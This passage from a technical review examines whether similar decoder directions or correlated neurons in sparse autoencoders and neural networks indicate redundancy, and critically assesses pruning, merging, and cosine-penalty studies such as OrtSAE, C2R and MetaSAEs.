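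Despite the ratio of 1.64, most dominant latents have no close neighbour. Depending on the type of SAE, between 0.2 and 3.8 per cent of the latents in the top quarter belonged to a similar pair. The figure was much higher for some SAEs, at 28.6 per cent in the widest ReLU SAEs for a one-layer model trained on simple stories. Similar pairs were also more common at the very top of the ranking than in the rest of the quarter. In ReLU SAEs, 26 per cent of the ten most dominant latents were similar to another latent in the top quarter. An explanation of a model's output based on its most active latents is therefore more likely to include similar directions than the average for the dictionary suggests.

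Zhang and Wang call the linked directions "near-identical", which is too strong for a cosine threshold of 0.7. Two directions at that threshold are 46 degrees apart, and only 49 per cent of each one's squared length lies along the other.

They also tested whether latents with similar decoder directions have similar meanings. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it most, and a second model turned each explanation into a vector. Over 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation between decoder cosine and the similarity of the explanations was 0.42. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs, so the result did not come from a few unusual SAEs.

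This is decent evidence that decoder cosine carries information about meaning, since the explanations came from the latents' inputs and the decoder directions describe their outputs. But a rank correlation of 0.42 leaves many exceptions, so it supports a claim about the average pair above the threshold and is too weak to justify calling any particular pair redundant.

### Feature sharding

The similar pairs among dominant latents had an average encoder cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for similar pairs in the other quarters. Zhang and Wang propose that some of these pairs result from what they call feature sharding. For example, an SAE might represent colour with several latents that write nearly the same direction but fire in different kinds of context. Only one would be active at a time, so the SAE would still look sparse. But someone tracing an output back to its causes would find a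 different latent in each context and might not notice that they all stand for colour.

Their main example is the pair of latents described earlier, one for "the" and one for possessives such as "whose", with a decoder cosine of 0.74. The two fired together 7 times in 192 short texts, which is a small overlap but more than chance would predict. If every text had the maximum length of 128 tokens, two independent latents that fired as often as these would have fired together about 0.7 times.

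To compare the two latents' effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", and kept the 18 on which neither latent fired at the last token. They then added each latent's decoder direction to the activations at that token and measured the change in the model's score for "aim" as the next word. This raised the score by an average of 0.56 for one latent and 0.61 for the other. Doing the same with two control latents, which fired about as often but had dissimilar decoder directions, raised it by only about 0.11 on average.

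The 18 changes produced by one latent had a cosine of 0.94 with those produced by the other. Even unrelated latents would show some of that similarity, because most of the changes were positive. The first latent raised the score on 15 phrases and the second on 16. If the changes were normally distributed, those counts would give unrelated latents a cosine of about 0.54. Correcting for this still leaves a correlation of roughly 0.9, so the two latents affected the same phrases in much the same way.

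The test covers only one word, though, and Zhang and Wang picked "aim" after an exploratory search. Two directions with a cosine of 0.74 will almost certainly promote some of the same words in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The experiment shows that these latents can have the same effect on a word while firing in different places, but not that their effects are the same overall.

Clear cases of sharding also seem to be uncommon. Zhang and Wang searched for pairs of features that had similar decoder directions and clearly different encoder directions, and that almost never fired together. Only about 3 or 4 per cent of the pairs with similar decoder directions met all three conditions. Still, more than half of the SAEs with an L0 below 50 contained at least one such pair.

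### Explanations for a high decoder cosine

A high decoder cosine between two latents has at least four possible explanations. The latents may be duplicates, represent one concept in different contexts, cover different parts of a curved feature, or stand for different concepts that share a component. The most useful additional evidence is when the latents fire. Zhang and Wang classified high-cosine pairs by how much the tokens that activated each latent overlapped, and compared them with low-cosine pairs whose latents fired about as often.

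| Firing pattern | Pairs with decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Matched pairs with decoder cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same tokens | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| One latent's tokens mostly within the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Largely separate tokens | 21.5% | 80.0% |

The pairs in the first row are candidates for duplication, because each latent fired on at least 80 per cent of the tokens that activated the other. The low figure for the matched pairs rules out firing frequency alone as the explanation for this overlap. But fewer than a third of the high-cosine pairs are in this row, so counting every pair above 0.7 as a duplicate would overstate the number of duplicates by a factor of more than three. Even the pairs in this row need a further check, since two latents can fire on the same tokens with unrelated strengths.

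Separate firing is much weaker evidence for sharding, because 80 per cent of low-cosine pairs also fire separately. One also needs to show that the two latents represent the same concept. Zhang and Wang gave a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examples of text that activated each latent, without telling it which pairs had similar directions. The model assessed each pair twice. It described the latents both times as two varieties of one broader concept in 15.8 per cent of the high-cosine pairs with separate firing, compared with 3.3 per cent of low-cosine pairs.

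One of the pairs it identified had a decoder cosine of 0.76. The first latent fired on "they" and the second on "he" and "she". The two latents never fired together in a fresh sample of text. Both times, the model described the latents as plural and singular forms of the third-person pronoun.

For more than half of the pairs in each group, the model had too little evidence to judge in at least one of its two attempts. Without those pairs, the figures are about 33 and 8 per cent. The difference suggests sharding, but most of the pairs the model could judge did not fit the description.

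Tiling is easier to recognise in a group of latents than in a pair. When latents tile a circle, each has a high cosine with its neighbours and lower cosines with latents further away, down to −1 on the opposite side. The latents should also fire in order as some property of the input changes, with adjacent ones overlapping. In a group that shares a single component, all the cosines can be about equal. If the latents tile only part of a circle, all the cosines may be high in both cases, but subtracting the group's average direction helps to distinguish them. After the subtraction, tiles on an arc still lie in the circle's two dimensions, whereas ten latents with pairwise cosines of 0.7 spread over nine dimensions.

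Shared components are probably common in large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with an SAE that represents three colours and three shapes. It could use six latents, two of which fire for each object, or nine, one for each combination. With nine, only one has to fire for each object, so a training penalty on active latents favours the larger set. If the colours and shapes have orthogonal directions of equal length, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5. Two latents made of four such components each would have a cosine of 0.75 if they shared three of them.

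To look for such components, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. For example, it represented a latent for Albert Einstein with components for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. When a language model saw only the descriptions of a latent's components, it picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The components accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the decoder directions. These results are good evidence that many latents are built partly from shared components, but they don't show that the latents contain nothing else.

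Sharding and shared components are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the latents can fire separately and promote some of the same words. The difference between the latents' decoder directions should distinguish them. For the "the" and "whose" latents, this difference is 0.72 times as long as either direction. One could add it to the model's activations and measure the change in the model's scores for every possible next word. If the scores barely changed, the latents would be two versions of one feature, as Zhang and Wang suggest. A large and consistent change, such as a shift towards words that follow possessives, would mean that the latents are related but have different effects.

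## What happens when similar units are removed or pushed apart

The most direct way to find out whether similar units are dispensable is to remove some of them and measure the damage.

### Keeping one neuron from each cluster

In 2020, Dalvi and colleagues discarded similar neurons from the language models BERT and XLNet. Each model produces 13 layers of 768 values for every word, which they treated as 9,984 neurons. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, and merged clusters of neurons as long as the average distance between them stayed below a threshold. They then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on those, for tasks such as labelling parts of speech and judging the sentiment of a sentence. With a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without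 lowering the average accuracy.

Duplication between pairs can't explain these percentages. A distance of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.3, so one neuron accounts for only 9 per cent of the other's variance. The neuron kept from a loose cluster is therefore a poor substitute for any one of its neighbours. Either the remaining neurons jointly made up for the removed ones, or the removed neurons were never necessary for the tasks. The clustering experiment doesn't include a comparison in which the same number of neurons is kept at random, so it can't show whether the clusters mattered at all.

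The discarded neurons also stayed in the language model, where later layers could still use them. The experiment therefore shows only that a new classifier can work without them, and doesn't test whether BERT can.

### Random subsets of a layer

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* tested random subsets of neurons in image classifiers, including ResNet50, whose last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a linear classifier trained on a random 20 per cent of these neurons came within 5 per cent of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer. Different random subsets gave almost the same accuracy.

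Neurons can be redundant without having near-copies. Suppose each of the 2,048 neurons computes a different random mixture of the same 100 signals. A typical pair then has a correlation of about 0.08 in absolute value, and even a neuron's nearest neighbour usually has a correlation below 0.4. Yet all 100 signals can be recovered from any 100 of the neurons by solving 100 equations, so the other 1,948 are dispensable. The redundancy is a property of the group rather than of any pair, as with the corners of a simplex. It can still be detected from the correlations taken together, because a spread of 0.1 among 2,048 units gives an effective dimension of about 95.

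Two of the study's findings fit this explanation. When k was above about 20 per cent of the layer's neurons, a classifier trained on k random neurons did about as well as one trained on the k directions in which the activations vary most. The effect also faded in narrow layers. When the last layer had only eight neurons, the classifier needed about 90 per cent of them to come close to full accuracy.

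The example with 100 signals also doesn't explain why random mixtures of all the neurons did clearly worse than the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Both would do equally well in the example, so the individual neurons must matter in some way that it leaves out.

The number of neurons that can be removed also depends on the task. If we accept a tenth less accuracy, ResNet50 can lose 90 per cent of the layer's neurons on CIFAR-10, 50 per cent on a similar dataset with 100 classes, and only 20 per cent on a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. The network's weights, and all the cosines between them, are the same in the three cases, so no statistic computed from the weights alone could determine all three percentages. The accuracy losses fell mainly on a few classes, so the average can understate the damage to those classes.

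The study also trained networks with dropout, and one with a penalty on the covariance between pairs of neurons. Neither method changed the number of dispensable neurons much. This would be expected if the redundancy is spread over groups of neurons, but the study tried only one strength of the covariance penalty.

### Merging similar neurons

Deleting a neuron is a strict test of redundancy, because even an exact copy needs a larger outgoing weight to compensate for the loss. Suppose two neurons have variance 1 and correlation r, and the second has outgoing weight w. Deleting the second neuron causes an error with variance w². Adding rw to the first neuron's outgoing weight reduces the error variance to w²(1 − r²). This is a 90 per cent reduction when r is 0.95, but only 9 per cent when r is 0.3.

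*Neuron Merging* (2020) compensated for ordinary pruning by folding the pruned neurons into the remaining ones to preserve the scale of the layer's output. It compared the results with those of plain pruning, without any retraining.

*Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) compared merging with magnitude pruning, which removes the neurons with the smallest weights. Across ten separately trained networks, merging clusters of similar neurons preserved accuracy better than pruning, even under heavy compression. When few neurons were left, clustering by weights worked better than clustering by activations. The best method clustered neurons by their weights and then used data to fit each merged neuron.

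This is decent evidence for weight similarity as a guide to compression. But merging differs from magnitude pruning both in how it chooses neurons and in compensating for the ones it loses. *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) helps separate these effects by also testing pruning with compensation. On the image classifier VGG11, clustering and compensated pruning both did better than plain pruning. Clustering was only slightly ahead of compensated pruning, so most of the gain there seems to have come from the compensation. In a small network for handwritten digits, clustering was clearly better than both. A cleaner test of similarity would merge random groups of neurons with the same compensation.

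### Removing two attention heads at once

If two units do the same job, removing both should have a different effect from what removing each alone would suggest. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on attention heads in a small network that decides whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. For each pair of important heads, they computed the cosine between the heads' average outputs over 3,000 jets. They switched off heads one at a time and in pairs, and measured how far the network's preference for "top quark" fell.

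The single-head figures below follow from the sums that they published for each pair. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

| Pair of heads | Cosine | Damage from removing each alone | Damage from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, heads 1 and 2 | 0.92 | 1.51 and 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Layer 1, heads 0 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.74 and 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Layer 1, heads 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.64 and 1.50 | 0.64 |
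| Layer 1, heads 0 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Layer 0, head 2 and layer 1, head 3 | 0.11 | 0.73 and 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Layer 0, head 1 and layer 1, head 3 | 0.07 | 1.51 and 1.50 | 2.57 |

For the three pairs with cosines between 0.90 and 0.95, removing both heads together did about 1.5 less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Rai and Ganguly take this as a sign of redundancy, with one head partly making up for the loss of the other. On that interpretation, cosine correctly identified the most redundant pairs.

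If removing two heads together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, this can mean that the heads depend on each other, which is nearly the opposite of redundancy. When a network needs both heads, removing one already does most of the possible damage, and removing the second adds little. When it needs only one of the two, removing either alone does little harm but removing both does a lot, so the joint damage is greater than the sum.

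The other problem is that, for all four pairs within a layer, the joint damage exactly equals the smaller of the two separate damages. For example, switching off heads 1 and 2 of layer 0 together did only half as much harm as switching off head 1 alone. One such match could be a coincidence, but four suggest that switching off the second head in a layer switched the first one back on. All the pairs with high cosines are within a layer, so this error would be enough to produce the reported agreement. I wouldn't count this result as support for cosine as a measure of redundancy until someone repeats the joint removals.

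### Predicting a unit from all the others

Redundancy spread over a group should show up as predictability. Zollikofer and colleagues compared three measures of redundancy, after rescaling every unit to mean 0 and variance 1:

- The pairwise measure is the average absolute correlation.
- Linear redundancy is the share of a unit's variance that a weighted sum of all the other units can predict, averaged over units.
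- Non-linear redundancy is the same share when a small neural network makes the prediction.

The average absolute correlation can't exceed the square root of the linear redundancy. If a unit's strongest correlation with any other unit is r, that other unit alone predicts a share r² of the first unit's variance, and all the other units together predict at least as much. But the average correlation can be far below this limit. In the paper's example with a scaled sum of 100 independent units, the linear redundancy is 1 although the average correlation is close to 0.

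Zollikofer and colleagues applied the measures to image models trained without labels (self-supervision). These models learn to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph. A model could meet that goal by giving every photograph the same vector, so some methods also penalise redundancy between units. Barlow Twins, for example, penalises the squared correlation between every pair of units. They replaced this penalty with a competing predictor, which is trained to fill in masked units from the visible ones while the main network is trained to make that impossible.

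| Penalty during training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 77.7% |
| Pairwise correlations (Barlow Twins) | 92.2% |
| Linear predictor, solved exactly | 92.7% |
| One-layer predictor, trained step by step | 90.4% |
| Three-layer predictor, trained step by step | 86.7% |

Penalising redundancy helped a great deal, but extending the penalty beyond pairs of units brought little or no further benefit. On the other two datasets, Barlow Twins did slightly better than the exact linear predictor. The three-layer predictor did poorly, but it also removed less redundancy, so its result shows only that this way of removing non-linear redundancy failed, not that removing it is harmful.

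The experiments also include a case where the pairwise measure missed a change in redundancy. These models have extra layers, called a projector, between the units used for later tasks and the place where training applies the penalty. Making the projector deeper steadily lowered the linear and non-linear redundancy of the units on CIFAR-10, but the average absolute correlation between pairs of units showed no clear trend.

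Less redundancy did not reliably mean a better model. When Zollikofer and colleagues varied the training settings for Barlow Twins and for the exact linear predictor, lower linear redundancy went with higher accuracy. Across different self-supervised methods, this relationship appeared on a larger set of photographs but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

### Penalising decoder cosines

Other researchers add a penalty during training that pushes an SAE's decoder directions apart. They mostly want to prevent absorption, in which a specific latent encodes some of what a general latent would otherwise encode. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a latent for the word "short" already encodes its first letter.

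Ordinary SAE training encourages latents that combine features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have orthogonal directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. Two separate latents would each fire with strength 1, for a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would reconstruct the same activations by firing with strength 1.41. A sparsity penalty favours the single latent because it uses fewer latents and less total activation. But the combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the "starts with S" latent, so a penalty on high cosines discourages it.

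Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) introduced a penalty of this kind in *OrtSAE*. Comparing all pairs in a large dictionary at every step would be slow, so their method divides the latents into random groups and penalises each latent's highest cosine within its group. They report 65 per cent less absorption than in traditional SAEs, 15 per cent less composition (independent features merging into one latent) and 9 per cent more distinct features. They also report 6 per cent better performance when latents are removed to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.

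In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) instead aimed to change one concept inside a language model without disturbing the others. Adding an amount δ along one latent's decoder direction changes the activation's dot product with another latent's direction by δ times the cosine between the two directions. The paper proves a limit on the resulting error in the outputs, and the part of this limit that comes from the intervention grows with the sum of the squares of these changes.

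The Welch bound limits how far a penalty can reduce the sum of a latent's squared cosines with all the others. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so this sum must be at least 27.4 on average. For random directions it is 28.4, so the penalty can remove overlap above the chance level but hardly any below it. In practice, most of the small overlaps have no effect, because only the SAE's most strongly activated latents fire.

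To test the idea, they trained four SAEs with different penalties on the squared dot products between decoder directions. They inserted each SAE into the middle of the language model, so that all information had to pass through it, and then adjusted the model's other weights to work with it. They found 12 latents for men's first names and 30 arithmetic word problems about men. Whenever the latent for one name fired, they switched it off and added the direction for another name. They tried every pairing of a name with a replacement on every problem, for a total of 3,960 tests.

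The new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of the answers without a penalty and in 74.9 per cent under the strongest penalty. The model solved about the same number of problems either way. In another example, replacing "Mike" with a latent for aquariums led the model to write about Aquaman, and it still reached the right answer.

Names improved substantially, but the evidence on side effects is less consistent. Miller and colleagues also measured how much of the original wording survived the swap. The share was 76.3 per cent without a penalty and 77.3 per cent under the strongest one, but it fell to 74.6 and 73.0 per cent under the two weaker penalties. The weaker penalties also reduced the overlap between decoder directions, so less overlap didn't always mean fewer side effects. Each penalty was tested on only one trained model, so some of these differences may be variation between training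 runs.

### Penalising scattered firing

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that a penalty on decoder directions addresses absorption only indirectly, since absorption is about when latents fire. Their own penalty treats a high cosine as a warning sign and then looks at the activations. For each latent i with nearest neighbour j, it adds

(cosine of i and j)² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖),

where ‖zᵢ‖ is the length of latent i's activation profile over a batch of inputs. Negative cosines count as zero.

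The second factor favours putting a concept in one latent. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one latent always represents it, its activation profile has length √100, or 10. If two latents cover 50 inputs each, their lengths add up to 2 × √50, or about 14.1. A standard penalty on the sum of activations is 100 in both cases, so it favours neither. The cosine factor keeps unrelated latents from being merged.

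The SAE can reduce this penalty by merging the firing of two similar latents or by pushing their decoder directions apart. The penalty therefore also lowers the cosines, although that isn't its main purpose.

Jin and colleagues compared their method with others on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2b, using 65,536 latents. Batch TopK is an ordinary SAE that keeps a fixed average number of latents active. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages it to keep general latents intact. The last two columns give intervention scores, and higher is better. One measures the removal of misleading cues, and the other how precisely removing latents affects a chosen class.

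| Type of SAE | Average nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Cue removal | Targeted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.037 |

Compared with the ordinary SAE, the other three have lower cosines, less absorption and better scores for interventions. This supports the idea that high decoder cosines are a symptom of something wrong. But the Matryoshka SAE does best on the last three measures with a cosine almost twice as high as OrtSAE's. Choosing the SAE with the lowest cosine would mean rejecting the one that works best for interventions. (It has a cost, since it preserved the language model's outputs slightly less well than the others.)

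Cosine and absorption diverged even more when Jin and colleagues applied C2R's penalty to all pairs instead of only nearest neighbours. The average nearest-neighbour cosine rose to 0.57, while absorption fell to 0.03. This variant noticeably distorted the model's outputs, so it isn't a good SAE, but it shows that absorption can nearly disappear while decoder directions become more alike.

### Penalising directions that others can rebuild

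A penalty on pairs can miss a latent built from many components, because its cosine with each of them may be low. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) therefore trains a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the decoder directions of the first. Leask and colleagues had done this with a finished SAE, but here the two train in alternation, and the first is penalised for every direction that the second can rebuild easily. The second SAE has only 1,800 components for 20,480 latents, so it can't simply memorise their directions.

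On GPT-2 Large, the best setting lowered the average absolute correlation between the latents' firing by 7.5 per cent. A language model's descriptions of the latents also became more useful, scoring 0.248 instead of 0.230, but the reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. The strongest penalty raised the error by 13 to 20 per cent and increased the correlations, possibly because it forced apart directions that were similar for good reason.

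The 7.5 per cent reduction may be an overestimate. The ordinary SAE used for comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215, with very little variation. If Levinson measured them all the same way, the reduction is closer to 2 per cent. His significance test also treats 209 million pairs of latents as independent observations, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

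His examples are better evidence that the penalty separates mixed meanings than that it reduces redundancy. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies", covering both the food and the files that websites store. The SAE trained with the penalty had one latent for the food and two for the files, but those two may overlap more than any two latents in the ordinary SAE.

### When training has targeted the cosine

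If an SAE was trained with a penalty on high cosines, low cosines mainly show that the training worked. Any change that lowers the cosines reduces the penalty, including changes that leave the redundancy in place.

For example, suppose two latents both write the direction c, and u is an unrelated direction that has no effect on the language model's outputs. Training can tilt one latent towards u and the other away from it, so that they write c + tu and c − tu. Their cosine falls from 1 to (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), which is 0.8 when t is 1/3 and 0 when t is 1. Both latents still have the same effect on the outputs.

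This disguise makes reconstruction worse, so we can check for it. When one of these latents reconstructs c alone, it misses a share (1 − cosine)/2 of the squared length, which is 10 per cent at a cosine of 0.8 and 50 per cent at a cosine of 0. A large drop in cosine is therefore more credible if reconstruction hardly changes, unless other latents cancel the unwanted parts. Jin and colleagues found that OrtSAE preserved the model's outputs about as well as the ordinary SAE, so large-scale disguise is unlikely there. It is harder to rule out in Levinson's results, where the reconstruction error rose.

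With 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average nearest-neighbour cosine would be about 0.09. OrtSAE (0.104) and C2R (0.099) are already close to that chance level. Doubling the strength of the C2R penalty lowered the cosine to 0.078 and reduced absorption a little further, but the SAE preserved the model's outputs less well. Below the chance level, few close pairs are left to separate, and the penalty mostly spreads the directions more evenly than chance would.

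Measures that the training didn't target, such as cue removal or the name swaps, provide better evidence. In the following table, the cosine and the other test agree if higher similarity went with more redundancy or worse interventions.

| Case | Similarity | Result of the test | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron kept per cluster in BERT (Dalvi and colleagues) | Average correlations as low as 0.3 within clusters | New classifiers could do without 85% of the neurons | No, far more neurons were dispensable than pairs suggest |
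| Random subsets of ResNet50's last layer (*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*) | The same weights for every task | Between 20% and 90% of the neurons were dispensable, depending on the task | No, one set of weight cosines can't fit every task |
| Merging neurons with similar weights (*Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*) | High within clusters | Accuracy held up better than with magnitude pruning | Yes, though compensation may explain part of the gain |
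| Attention heads in the same layer (Rai and Ganguly) | Cosines of 0.90 to 0.95 | Joint damage was below the sum of the separate damages | Unclear, because the joint removals may have failed |
| Deeper projectors (Zollikofer and colleagues) | No clear trend in average correlation | Units became harder to predict from one another | No |
| OrtSAE compared with an ordinary SAE (Jin and colleagues) | Cosine fell from 0.33 to 0.10 | Less absorption and better cue removal | Yes |
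| Matryoshka SAE compared with OrtSAE (Jin and colleagues) | Cosine was higher, at 0.19 compared with 0.10 | Less absorption and better interventions | No |
| Swapping names, strongest penalty (Miller and colleagues) | Lowest overlap between decoder directions | The right name appeared in 75% of answers instead of 62% | Yes |
| Swapping names, weaker penalties (Miller and colleagues) | Lower overlap than without a penalty | Less of the original wording survived | No |
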